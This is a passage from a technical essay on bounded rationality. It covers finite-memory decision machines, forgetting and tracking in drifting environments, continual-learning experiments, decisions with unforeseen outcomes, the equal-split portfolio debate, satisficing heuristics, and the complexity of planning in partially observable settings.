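| 3 | 36.8% | 31.6% | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 18.6% | 16.7% | 16.5% |
| 9 | 14.2% | 6.2% | 4.0% | 3.8% |

The machine gets closer to the limit as δ shrinks, but δ can't be zero. If it were, a five-state machine that started in the middle would never leave the first extreme state it reached, and its conclusion would be wrong 30.8% of the time.

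If there are more than two possible observations, a machine with plenty of time and little memory should respond only to the most telling ones, even if they are rare. If it receives the tosses in batches of three, for example, it should move only after three heads or three tails and ignore the other 72% of batches. The value of r then rises to 11.4, and five states allow an error rate of 0.8%.

A machine that keeps a tally does much worse. It has to count the tosses as well as the heads, and recording both for three tosses takes ten states. Going by the majority of three tosses gives the wrong answer 35% of the time, while Hellman and Cover's ten-state design can bring the error rate close to 2.5%.

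### What randomness and a clock are worth

The machine needs a source of randomness besides the coin to leave an extreme state only once in a hundred times. In *On Memory Saved by Randomization*, Hellman and Cover (1971) proved that for any number of states, there are problems in which every machine of that size without randomness does hardly better than guessing, while a two-state machine with randomness is almost always right.

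But Hellman (1972), in *The Effects of Randomization on Finite-Memory Decision Schemes*, proved that for any one problem, randomness saves at most a fixed number of bits, however large the memory is. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023), in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory*, describe a machine without randomness that waits for long runs of heads or tails. By their formula, it needs about twice as many states as the randomised machine for the two coins here, which is one extra bit.

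A clock that didn't count towards the machine's memory would remove the limit. Thomas Cover designed a four-state machine whose error rate falls to zero. It checks for an unbroken run of heads in one block of tosses and an unbroken run of tails in the next, and changes its guess when it finds one. The required runs slowly get longer. If the coin favours heads, long runs of heads keep turning up, but long runs of tails eventually stop. However, tracking the current block requires a count of tosses, and a count that grows forever needs unlimited memory. Berg and colleagues therefore exclude rules that depend on the time.

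The coin machines have unlimited observations, and some problems require a huge number when memory is short. Suppose an agent has to learn a hidden string of d bits. Each observation gives a random set of positions and whether the number of ones there is odd or even. An agent with about d² bits of memory can store about d of these observations and solve them as equations. Berg and colleagues report Raz's proof that an agent with fewer than d²/25 bits needs at least 2^(d/25) observations. For a string of 1,000 bits, an agent with fewer than 40,000 bits of memory needs at least about a trillion observations.

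### First impressions and stubborn beliefs

The economist Andrea Wilson used this kind of machine to explain why people cling to their opinions in *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2003). In her model, an agent receives signals about which of two claims is true, and after each signal there is a small chance that it has to decide. If it expects a long wait before deciding, the best policy is again to ignore nearly all evidence once it reaches an extreme state. Wilson proved that the agent would never gain by departing from this policy partway through.

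Early signals can therefore count for too much. Suppose two agents each have four memory states, numbered 1 to 4, where 4 is the strongest belief that the claim is true. One starts in state 2 and the other in state 3. Both receive one signal against the claim and then two in favour. The first moves down to state 1 and will probably stay there, ignoring the other two signals. The second moves down to 2 and then up to 4. Both are now more convinced of what they already believed. Wilson compares this to a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of capital punishment read the same studies and both groups became surer of their views.

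The model also produces beliefs that are too strong at first and too weak later. Consider an agent with three states that starts in the middle one and receives signals that are right 60% of the time. One signal in favour moves it to the top state, where it will be right 69% of the time in the long run, so it is 69% confident when the signal justifies only 60%. After twenty signals in favour and none against, it should be more than 99.9% confident, but it has no higher state to move to and remains at 69%.

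So these biases can be part of an optimal policy, but that doesn't establish that they are part of one in people. Four memory states hold only two bits, and the readers in the 1979 experiment could presumably remember much more. Other models of limited memory also predict different mistakes. *Optimally Imprecise Memory and Biased Forecasts* (2022) derives over-reaction to news from a penalty on memory complexity, whereas an agent in one of Wilson's extreme states hardly reacts at all.

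### When old evidence goes out of date

Ignoring most evidence is a good policy only if the truth stays the same. Suppose that someone occasionally replaces the 0.6 coin with the 0.4 coin, or the reverse, with a chance of one in a thousand at each toss. The five-state machine now has these error rates:

| Probability of leaving an extreme (δ) | Coin never changes | Coin changes every 1,000 tosses on average |
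|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 27.7% |
| 0.1 | 18.6% | 20.7% |
| 0.01 | 16.7% | 30.1% |

The machine that is slowest to switch performs best in a fixed world and worst in a changing one. After a change, it needs about 410 tosses on average to get from one extreme memory state to the other, while the simple design needs 12.

The same problem arises when an agent can store exact numbers. Suppose a quantity drifts at random, with a variance of 0.01 per step, and the agent reads it with noise of variance 1. If the agent averages its last n readings, the expected squared error of its estimate is:

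1/n + 0.01 · (n − 1)(2n − 1) / (6n)

The first term comes from the noise and falls as n rises. The second comes from the drift, because the quantity has moved since the older readings were taken.

| Readings averaged | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.012 | 0.21 |
| 17 | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.162 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.328 | 0.34 |
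| 1,000 | 0.001 | 3.328 | 3.33 |

An agent that averages a thousand readings does worse than one that remembers only the latest. With equal weights, seventeen readings are best.

An even better method stores a single number. After each reading, the agent moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards the reading, so the weight of older readings fades. With α = 0.095, the squared error is 0.095, compared with 0.111 for the average of seventeen readings. With this α, the method is the long-run form of the Kalman filter, the standard way to estimate a moving quantity from noisy readings. If the drift and noise follow bell curves with known variances, discounting old readings this way is optimal, even for an agent that could keep them all.

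The right rate of forgetting depends on how fast the quantity moves. A forgetting rate of α = 0.01 gives an error of 0.50, and α = 0.5 gives 0.34. In *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) studied a similar quantity that drifts but tends to return to its average. They limited how much information the agent's estimate could hold and treated the rounding of the estimate as random noise. They found that the best α doesn't depend on this limit, so an agent with a coarse memory should forget at the same rate as one with a perfect memory.

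To calculate α, the agent must know how fast the quantity changes. Kumar and colleagues tested a method that adjusts α from experience, and it settled on the best value. But their version still used the rate of change to model the rounding, and they didn't count the memory the adjustment uses.

### Choosing among options that drift

Forgetting does more harm when the agent learns only about the options it tries. Suppose it chooses one of K options in each of T rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1. The options' average rewards may change from one round to the next. The largest change in any option between consecutive rounds, summed over all rounds, is at most V. The agent's regret is the expected shortfall of its total reward compared with always choosing the option that is currently best.

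Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, proved that the lowest worst-case regret grows in proportion to:

(K · V)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

They also found a policy that achieves this rate, apart from a factor that depends on the logarithm of K. If the rewards never change, regret can grow as slowly as √T.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose the rounds come in batches of length L, and in each batch a randomly chosen option is slightly better than the rest. With L rounds to test K options, the agent can't reliably detect an advantage much smaller than √(K/L), so it loses about that much per round. Shorter batches increase this loss, but the limit V on total change restricts how short they can be. Each of the T/L batches uses about √(K/L) of the permitted change. Setting (T/L) · √(K/L) equal to V gives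 L = K^(1/3) · (T/V)^(2/3), and multiplying the loss per round, √(K/L), by T rounds gives the formula.

With two options, a total change of 4 and a million rounds, the batches are 5,000 rounds long and the regret is about 20,000, or 0.02 per round, ignoring constant factors. With the same total change over a thousand rounds, the regret is about 0.2 per round. The agent can get arbitrarily close to the best average reward if the world changes less and less often. But if the total change grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as it does when rewards drift at a steady rate, the regret per round does not approach zero.

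The agent can forget by starting afresh at regular intervals, using only recent observations, or gradually discounting old ones. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, proved that all three methods achieve the optimal rate when used in versions of a common policy that favours options whose rewards are still uncertain. The choice may still matter in practice, because the theorem ignores constant factors and concerns only the worst case.

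### A fixed world that is too large to remember

In 2007, Richard Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver argued that an agent may need to keep learning even if the world never changes. If it can't store everything worth knowing, it should learn what is useful now and replace it when something else becomes useful. They called this tracking. Under Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis, many worlds are far larger than any agent in them, so agents would often be unable to store everything worth knowing.

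Kumar and colleagues illustrate the argument with an agent that predicts electricity prices, which follow a different pattern in each of two seasons. A large agent learns both patterns and can then stop learning, but a small one has room for only one, so it must relearn each pattern when its season returns.

For example, let the average price be 60 in one season and 40 in the other, with daily noise of variance 25 and 180 days per season. An agent that can store only one number and never changes it does best with 50, which gives a squared error of 100 in estimating the average price. If it instead moves its number a tenth of the way towards each day's price, the squared error averages about 13. An agent that stores both averages and knows the season has almost no error. Tracking the price is therefore much better than any fixed estimate when an agent can store only one number, though worse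 than storing both averages if it has the memory to do so.

The argument depends on conditions staying the same for a while. If the average switched between 60 and 40 every day, the tracking agent would always be a day late. Its squared error would be about 112, which is higher than the error from always guessing 50.

Kumar and colleagues propose judging agents by their average reward over an unlimited future, subject to a limit on computation per step. By this standard, forgetting is harmless if the information will never be useful again, and does little harm if the agent can relearn it quickly. They give the example of a software engineer who has forgotten a programming language but picks it up again for a year-long project. Many tests of continual learning instead reward agents for remembering old tasks, whether or not those tasks will return. But an average over an unlimited future ignores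 any finite period, so an agent that performs terribly for its first 10,000 steps can still get a perfect score.

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) object to imposing limits on an agent from outside, because such limits are ad hoc and restrict the gains from making the agent larger. They proved that an agent of any finite size whose goal is what they call interactivity is suboptimal if it stops learning. In practice, they measure interactivity by how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors. An agent that stops learning scores zero by definition, so the theorem doesn't settle whether an agent with some other goal has to keep learning.

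Continual learning is also hard to do well. In an experiment by Lewandowski and colleagues, a deep network with the usual nonlinear units failed to sustain interactivity, while a deep linear network sustained it and did better with more layers. The agents observed only their own actions, so the result may not carry over to ordinary tasks. According to a summary of a talk, Javed from Amii, a Canadian research institute, warns that methods that work well for an agent larger than its problem can fail in a big world. Javed favours algorithms that need little computation and never stop learning.

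### Foraging when the rewards switch

In *Forager*, Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested learning agents in a grid world where they collect mushrooms and see only the squares around them. One task has two mushroom patches that look alike. At first, purple mushrooms in the upper patch are worth 4 points and yellow ones −2, while every mushroom in the lower patch is worth −8 or −14. After a hidden switch, every mushroom in the upper patch has a negative value, and in the lower patch yellow mushrooms are worth 4 points and purple ones −2. The rewards keep switching back and forth over ten million steps.

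The researchers ran each agent 30 times and also tested copies that stopped learning after five million steps. The frozen copies of two standard agents, DQN and PPO, earned less because they could forage well only in the patch that was good when they stopped learning. PPO also got steadily worse when it kept learning, because its network gradually lost the ability to learn, a problem called loss of plasticity. Pulling the network's weights back towards their starting values prevented the decline, but PPO still earned much less than a search program that knew the whole grid and all the rewards.

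Adding memory helped more. A version of PPO with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, came very close to the search program's performance and didn't lose plasticity. Freezing its weights still lowered its reward, so it was relearning after the switches as well as remembering. But its frozen copy did better than the frozen copies of agents without memory, which suggests that remembering had replaced some of the relearning.

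The tested agents depended on continual learning in these experiments, but other agents might not. In principle, an agent with enough memory could learn the schedule and anticipate each switch. Tang and colleagues accept that in versions of their world with fixed rewards, some agents with a narrow view could still settle on a good policy and stop learning. They think their own agents are probably too limited to do this.

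Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues had criticised earlier tests in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) for changing in unnatural ways and for being too small compared with the agent. The hardest task in *Forager* has four species of mushroom whose values fluctuate. After the agent has eaten 10,000 of one species, that species dies out and a new one with a different colour and different rewards replaces it. After ten million steps, no learning agent did better than a program that searched the squares it could see, though that program, unlike the learners, was given the current rewards.

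## Deciding when the possible outcomes cannot be listed

The mushrooms that appear late in *Forager* have new colours and new rewards, but an agent can still only eat them or leave them alone. Outside a simulation, an action can have a result that nobody thought of. An agent can't assign a probability to a result it doesn't know is possible.

Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing: Integrating Two Traditions*, distinguish three situations. Under risk, the agent knows all the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under ambiguity, it knows the outcomes but not the probabilities. Under uncertainty, it can't list all the outcomes. Suppose an agent bets on what it will draw from an urn. It faces risk if it knows the urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, ambiguity if it knows the urn holds red and black balls but not in what proportions, and uncertainty if the urn might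 hold anything.

If nobody can list a problem's possible outcomes, no computer could solve it, however large. This kind of uncertainty differs from the intractability of chess, which a large enough computer could solve.

### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage published the standard theory of choice with subjective probabilities in 1954. The theory requires a complete list of the possible states of the world, and a known consequence for every action in every state. Nobody can make such a list for a whole life, so people use what Savage called small worlds, simplified lists that cover a single decision.

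Someone planning a picnic might consider only whether it will rain. Suppose a picnic in the park is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, and a picnic in the village hall is worth 6 either way. With a 65% chance of dry weather, the park is worth 6.5, so it is the better choice. But if there is also a 10% chance that something else spoils the park, such as a locked gate, the park is worth only 5.85 and the hall is better. The planner can't find this mistake by checking the arithmetic, which is correct. Leaving out something that affects both places equally, such as a guest falling ill, doesn't change which place is better.

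Savage used the picnic as an example of a problem to which people should not apply the theory, because things can happen that the planner cannot foresee. Economists have since tried to extend the theory to agents that know their list of possible outcomes is incomplete.

### Making room for "none of the above"

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, build the list of states from the agent's actions and their possible consequences. Each state specifies the consequence of every action. With two actions and two consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, there are 3² = 9, and if it discovers a third action instead, there are 2³ = 8.

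Columbus presumably considered that he might drown, turn back or reach India, but he could not have listed discovering a new continent among the possible outcomes. The first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in 1942, was a new action with familiar consequences, such as electricity and explosions. An agent can also know of an action and a consequence before discovering that they are linked. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, unaware that the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever.

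In ordinary Bayesian updating, new information rules out some states, and the agent divides their probability among the remaining states in proportion to the probability each already had. Karni and Vierø reverse this. When new states appear, the agent takes probability from the old states proportionally, so their ratios stay the same.

An agent in this model never expects a discovery until it happens. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, correct this by adding a consequence x, which means "none of the above". The agent gives x a probability under each action, and a utility that reflects how much it fears or welcomes the unknown. The value of an action a is then:

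V(a) = Σ P(c | a) · u(c) + P(x | a) · u(x)

The sum runs over all the consequences c that the agent can describe.

Their example is a choice between an old medicine with a long record and a new one that did better in trials but might have unforeseen side effects. Suppose the old one works in 70% of cases and never has unforeseen effects. The new one works in 76% of cases, fails in 19% and has an unforeseen effect in 5%. If success is worth 1, failure 0 and the unforeseen effect u(x), the old medicine is worth 0.70 and the new one 0.76 + 0.05 · u(x). The patient should take the new one unless u(x) is below −1.2. A patient who ignored the unforeseen effect would give the new medicine an 80% chance of success (0.76/0.95) and always prefer it.

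If doctors then discover that the new medicine can cause joint pain, the patient might put the chances at 72% for success, 18% for failure, 6% for joint pain and 4% for something still unforeseen. The theory requires success to remain four times as likely as failure, but it doesn't determine the other two figures. The chance of further surprises could also rise. Karni and Vierø suggest that mapping unknown regions of the Earth left people with less to discover, whereas finding the structure of DNA showed them how much they still didn't know.

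They defend the theory's lack of a rule for the probability of new events by pointing out that Bayesian theory has no rule for an agent's first probabilities either. That is fair, but it means that the theory keeps an agent's beliefs consistent without determining how much the agent should worry. The fixed ratios are also a strong assumption, since a newly found side effect might show that the trials were badly run. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) relax the model so that a discovery can also rule out some of the old states.

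The theory suggests a way to tell whether people allow for unknown outcomes. A patient might bet that a new medicine is more likely to succeed than the old one, but still take the old one. That choice would contradict the bet if the patient believed that success and failure were the only possible outcomes.

### Decision trees with missing branches

In a decision tree, each branch is a choice or an event, and each path ends in an outcome. Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, doubts that an agent can in practice use a list of all conceivable states, even one with a catch-all entry. Hammond's agent instead uses a tree it knows is incomplete in two ways.

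The tree is truncated, because the agent cuts off branches that it can't analyse. At each cut, it writes down a number that estimates how much the missing part would be worth if it made the best choices from there on. A chess program's evaluation function and the terminal cost in the broom example do the same job. The tree can also be "enlivened", which means that a branch nobody modelled can sprout from the middle of an existing one. Suppose the agent gives this a probability η after a certain choice. If the existing branch is worth V and the agent's estimate for the unmodelled one is G, the choice is worth:

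(1 − η) · V + η · G

Hammond illustrates this with Odysseus and the Sirens. A naive sailor's decision tree has two branches: sail past the Sirens' island and get home early, or take a detour and get home late. The sorceress Circe tells Odysseus that sailors who hear the Sirens stay on the island and die. She then explains that the crew can block their ears with wax, and finally that Odysseus can listen safely if the crew ties him to the mast. Each piece of advice adds a branch to the tree.

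Without Circe's help, a sailor could still allow for trouble. Suppose getting home early is worth 10 and taking the detour and getting home late is worth 8. If the sailor assigns a 10% chance to something unforeseen on the short route and values it at −20, the short route is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, so the detour is better. With a 5% chance, the short route is worth 8.5 and the sailor takes it. The sailor can decide sensibly without imagining the Sirens, but the decision depends on the probability and value assigned to something unforeseen, and there is hardly any evidence for either.

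Hammond's formula closely resembles Karni and Vierø's. In both, the agent multiplies the probability of the unknown by a value for it and then maximises as usual. The main difference is that u(x) measures how the agent feels about an unknown consequence, while G is an estimate of the worth of a whole future, including the agent's later decisions. Hammond concludes that the earlier justifications for maximising expected utility also apply to these trees. He accepts that a fully rational agent would also need good reasons for its values of G.

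In chess, a program can estimate G by playing out many partly random games from a position and averaging the results. That works because the rules are built into the program. An agent can't simulate an event it hasn't thought of, so outside games it has to rely on rougher methods. Hammond mentions scenario planning, in which a firm studies a range of futures that would affect its policy instead of only the most likely ones.

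An agent can also fail to add a branch that is easy to see. In 2006, the world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik allowed the program Deep Fritz to checkmate him in one move. He said afterwards that he had planned his losing move five moves earlier and rechecked the line repeatedly. Hammond's explanation is that Kramnik kept using his old tree after the position had changed.

In Hammond's view, an agent should satisfice when choosing how much detail to include in its model, then take the best option within that model. This corresponds to Simon's idea of finding the optimum of a simplified world. It works well if the agent can estimate the numbers in its model accurately enough, which can be hard, as in investment.

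### Dividing money among assets

In 1952, the economist Harry Markowitz showed how to divide money among assets to get the best trade-off between a high average return and a low variance. The calculation requires an average return and a variance for each asset, and a covariance for each pair. That makes 350 numbers for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The 1/N rule, which Markowitz used for his own retirement savings, puts the same amount into each asset and requires none of these numbers.

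In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared the equal split with 14 models on seven sets of real returns. The models were Markowitz's method and extensions of it, many of which aim to reduce estimation error. The researchers judged each portfolio on returns that came after the period used to estimate the model, using three measures: the return per unit of risk, the safe return an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio, and the amount of trading required. No model was consistently better than the equal split.

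DeMiguel and colleagues also estimated how much data an optimiser would need before it did better, using calculations and simulations with figures from the US stock market. It would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50, while the models in their comparison had ten years.

The usual explanation divides a rule's average squared error into parts:

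error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the rule's average answer, over all the samples of data it might have received, is from the truth. Variance is how much its answers change from one sample to another. Noise is the part of the error that no rule can remove. A rule with many adjustable numbers can have low bias but high variance, for the same reason that planning over a long horizon can overfit a model learned from little data.

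An investor can hold two assets whose returns vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 20% a year. Asset A returns 2 percentage points a year more than B on average. The investor's score is the average return minus the variance. The best portfolio has 62.5% in A, and an equal split scores 0.125 percentage points a year less. The investor knows the variances but has to estimate the gap between the average returns from past data. After ten years, the estimate has a standard error of 8.9 points, more than four times the true gap. If the investor optimises using this estimate, the share put into A has a standard deviation of 56 percentage points, and the resulting portfolio often requires borrowing one asset and selling it to buy more of the other.

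The table gives the average loss in percentage points a year. The cautious rule starts from the equal split and moves only part of the way towards the optimiser's portfolio.

| Years of data | Equal split | Optimiser | Cautious rule at its best | Best fraction of the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 2.500 | 0.119 | 5% |
| 50 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 20% |
| 200 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 50% |
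| 1,000 | 0.125 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 83% |

More data doesn't reduce the equal split's loss, which comes entirely from bias, but it does shrink the optimiser's loss, which comes entirely from variance. If σ is the standard deviation of each asset and d is the gap between their average returns, the optimiser does better after 2σ²/d² years. That is 200 years with a gap of 2 points, but only 22 with a gap of 6 points. The equal split is hard to beat when the assets are so alike that dividing the money equally is nearly right.

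### Replies and later tests

*In Defense of Optimization*, by Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington, argues that the equal split came out ahead because the optimisers estimated average returns from short stretches of recent history. With longer histories, or even with simple but plausible assumptions about returns, they found that optimised portfolios usually did better. An article in Benefits Canada, a trade magazine on pensions, similarly objects that the equal split ignores essential investment knowledge. This reply is most convincing when the assets differ in kind. An investor choosing between shares and government bonds has reasons to expect different returns and risks without having to infer the difference from ten years of prices.

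The original result has also held up in a later test. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, replicated the comparison with the same investment strategies and found the equal split still hard to beat. Other researchers have designed optimising rules that they say beat it. Bowei Li points out that the inventors of 13 such rules tested them in different settings. Li therefore compares the rules over many datasets, since a handful of datasets can favour one rule by chance.

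Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who studies simple rules, has popularised the figure of 500 years. In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins checked it against the academic papers and found that the story "gets messier". The figure assumes a market whose properties stay the same for centuries. With real returns, no model was consistently better, though some may have done better on some datasets.

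The cautious rule in the table is a stronger alternative to the equal split than the plain optimiser is. The investor doesn't know the true gap in returns, so can't calculate the ideal fraction. But with 50 years of data, any fraction up to 40% does at least as well as the equal split. With ten years, the limit is about 10% and the investor can gain at most 0.006 points a year, so the equal split is very nearly the best available choice.

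### How used-car dealers set prices

The equal split is a simple rule, but it isn't satisficing, because it involves no search and no aspiration level. Used-car dealers do satisfice. Florian Artinger and Gigerenzer studied their online prices in *Heuristic Pricing in an Uncertain Market* (2016). Artinger and colleagues report that nearly all the dealers started with a high price, kept it for a fixed time, and then lowered it, usually by a set amount, until the car sold. This is close to Simon's house seller, who doesn't know the distribution of offers.

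The rule explains why a dealer may ask different prices for two almost identical cars. Suppose a dealer asks 10,000 euros for a car and takes off 300 every four weeks. After eight weeks the price is 9,400, but a matching car that arrives that day starts at 10,000. An equilibrium model fitted the average price and the spread of prices across the market, but only the dealers' rule correctly predicted how the price of a car changed over time.

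Dealers also adapted the rule to their surroundings, waiting less time before cutting a price where more people lived and more dealers competed. This makes sense because an unsold car in a busy market is probably too expensive, while one in a quiet market may have had few potential buyers. The pattern suggests that dealers had learned what works locally. It is weaker evidence that they maximized their profits, since testing that would require comparing those profits with the profits from other rules.

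### Whether satisficing can beat optimising

Artinger and colleagues claim that under uncertainty, satisficing rules are no longer second best and "can be the best one can do". Much of their evidence comes from prediction. Shops often treat customers as active if they have bought something within a certain number of days, and as lost otherwise. The cut-off serves as an aspiration level. Two researchers set out to show that a statistical model was better than this simple rule, but in data from three industries, the rule predicted future purchases equally well or better. In a later test on 60 datasets, the rule also did better than logistic regression and random forests, a machine-learning method designed to resist overfitting.

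A rule that uses one piece of evidence can succeed because the rest often wouldn't change the answer. Suppose a model adds up three clues for or against a purchase, with weights of 4, 2 and 1. The first clue outweighs the other two together, so it always decides the result. An agent that looks only at that clue has the same bias as the full model and less variance, since it doesn't have to estimate the other weights. Many real problems come close to this. In half of 51 datasets that Özgür Şimşek examined, rules that chose between two options using the first clue that distinguished them agreed with linear models in at least 90% of comparisons. In a separate study of 63 datasets, simple rules did well with little data but lost their advantage as the data increased.

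However, we can learn little from these tests about decisions whose outcomes nobody can list. The researchers knew that a customer would either buy or not, and lacked only the probabilities. By Artinger and colleagues' own definitions, that is ambiguity. They also acknowledge that the explanation by bias and variance assumes the data comes from a stable population. A simple rule may well work better when the world changes, because it relies on fewer estimates, but it can also fail. The historian Allan Lichtman predicts US presidential elections with 13 yes-or-no questions, and picks the challenger if six or more of the answers go against the party in power. Artinger and colleagues report that his method was right in every election from 1984 to 2020. In 2024 he used it to predict a win for Kamala Harris, who lost. If a thousand forecasters had tossed coins to predict the ten earlier elections,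 about one would also have been right every time.

The phrase "better than optimising" is also hard to interpret. If nobody can list the outcomes, nobody can calculate the best policy in advance, so an agent's loss has no definite value when it decides. Researchers can only compare the results of several rules afterwards. A simple rule that wins has beaten the other rules tested, under the conditions tested, but it has not beaten the optimum. The optimiser that lost had found the best answer to a model that was wrong or badly estimated.

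Artinger and colleagues argue that the agent cannot optimise the trade-off between bias and variance, because calculating the bias requires knowing the process that generates the data, which the agent does not know. The agent can still find a useful compromise, as the cautious investor shows. Choosing a simple rule raises a similar problem, since the agent has to know which rule suits the situation.

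In practice, people often combine the two approaches. Researchers designed a rule for the Bank of England that uses three questions to identify banks at risk of failing. If a bank's capital is less than 4.1% of its total exposure, the rule classifies it as vulnerable, however good its other figures are. A version with thresholds and question order estimated from data was better than a standard regression at predicting which banks were vulnerable. In the most accurate version, experts chose the questions and their order, and the thresholds were set statistically. This is a satisficing rule whose designers used optimisation to decide what counts as good enough.

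## Two mail robots that must think before a deadline

The experts behind the Bank of England's rule optimised before anyone had to use it, but a robot that plans its own work has to fit both planning and acting into the time it has. In *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, Hansson and Mayer imagine a robot mailman that has an eight-hour workday to deliver packages in an office building. Planning counts towards the eight hours, so a robot that needs nine hours to compute a perfect route runs out of time before it can deliver any packages.

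At the time, most programs for finding routes or solving puzzles guaranteed the shortest solution. Hansson and Mayer preferred a broader standard, under which a solution is optimal if its user prefers it to every other, counting the time and memory spent finding it. They compare the user to a general choosing between two colonels. One would produce a brilliant and safe battle plan in three days, and the other a riskier plan in under three hours. The general would take the safer plan if both were already finished, but if time is short, the faster colonel is the better choice.

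### Why the mailman can't guarantee the best route

To guarantee the best solution, a program has to find it and verify that no better one exists. In a large enough building, the verification alone takes more than eight hours. Hansson and Mayer conclude that an agent with limited resources can't guarantee optimal solutions to problems that are large enough.

A round trip through n offices has n!/2 possible routes to check, since a route and its reverse are equally long. A robot that checks a million routes a second needs 52 minutes for 13 offices and 12 hours for 14. Bellman's method, which reuses the best routes through smaller groups of offices, takes roughly n² · 2ⁿ steps. At a million steps a second, it handles 25 offices in just under six hours but needs more than twelve for 26, so it raises the limit from 13 offices to 25 without removing it.

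The argument assumes that the time needed for verification grows exponentially, but in some problems it doesn't. If all the offices lie along one corridor with the mail room at one end, every route has to reach the last office and come back. A robot that walks to the end and back, delivering on the way, therefore takes a shortest route. This proof is just as short for a thousand offices. The impossibility applies to problems that lack such a short proof.

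A robot can also have the best route without being able to prove it. If it always goes to the nearest office it hasn't visited, it will sometimes follow the shortest route by luck, and then it loses nothing. It may need little computation to prove that its route is close to the best. If the robot can show that no route takes less than 95 minutes, and its own takes 100, it knows it is losing at most five minutes.

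### The paradox of checking

Hansson and Mayer argue that even an agent with unlimited resources can't guarantee optimality in their broader sense, as long as it would rather use fewer resources than more. They measure computation by the number of positions a program examines:

1. To produce the best path, the program must examine at least the positions along it.
2. If it examines any others, the same path found with less computation would be preferable, so the program's solution isn't optimal.
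3. It must therefore examine only the positions along the best path. But then it hasn't looked at any alternatives, so it can't know that none of them was shorter.

Verifying a solution therefore makes it worse. Hansson and Mayer compare this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which observing something disturbs it.

A small example shows where the paradox comes from. Each morning, one of the mail robot's two routes takes 10 minutes and the other takes 30, and each is equally likely to be the faster one. The robot can work out the faster route in 2 minutes from the lift timetable in its memory, so the trip always takes 12 minutes if it checks. If it guesses, the trip takes 20 minutes on average. Checking never gives the best possible result, because a correct guess would be 2 minutes faster. But no robot can guess correctly every morning, and over many mornings checking saves an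 average of 8 minutes a day.

The rival solution in step 2 is like the correct guess. A program can find the best path for one problem without looking elsewhere, by luck or because someone built the answer in, but it can't do this for a range of problems. The paradox disappears once we compare programs over many mornings. A designer can prove in advance that checking is better than guessing, without using any of the robot's time. Hansson and Mayer allow for this when they say that only prior knowledge could make a guarantee possible.

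Their own proposal was to predict how well different programs would do and pick one accordingly. They tested it on the Eight Puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a square frame. The program looked a fixed number of moves ahead before each move. The imaginary user considered a 20-move solution in eight minutes about as good as a 93-move solution in four. For each level of difficulty, the researchers ran 1,000 puzzles and let a statistical model choose how far to look ahead. The model's choice gave the best result 88.3% of the time, and its worst choices lost less than 0.1% of the attainable utility. This is a toy problem, but it shows that an agent may be able to choose a good planner without knowing the best plan.

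### Planning when part of the state is hidden

A real mailman would also have to plan without knowing which lifts are broken or which people are away. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent's observations reveal only part of the state. The best action can then depend on everything the agent has observed so far. With two possible observations per step, a plan for ten decisions has to specify an action for each of 1,023 histories.

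Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, classified the difficulty of finding the best policy by what the agent can observe:

| What the agent observes | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The full state | Solvable in polynomial time |
| Nothing | NP-complete |
| Part of the state | PSPACE-complete |

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Under the standard assumptions of complexity theory, no algorithm solves either kind in polynomial time.

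Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that an agent most likely couldn't follow an optimal policy using only polynomial time and memory while it acts, even after unlimited computation in advance.

If there is no limit on the number of steps, the problem can be undecidable, which is worse than intractable. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that no program can always determine whether any policy does better than a given threshold, even when the agent discounts later rewards. A discounting agent can still calculate the best value as accurately as it likes by ignoring the distant future, but if that value is extremely close to the threshold, the agent may never find out which side the value is on.

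Accepting a policy that is less than optimal doesn't always make the problem easier either. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), efficient algorithms are unlikely to guarantee a policy even within a constant factor of the best. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers agents limited to policies with short descriptions. Finding the best of these policies is in a lower complexity class than PSPACE, but it is still hard.

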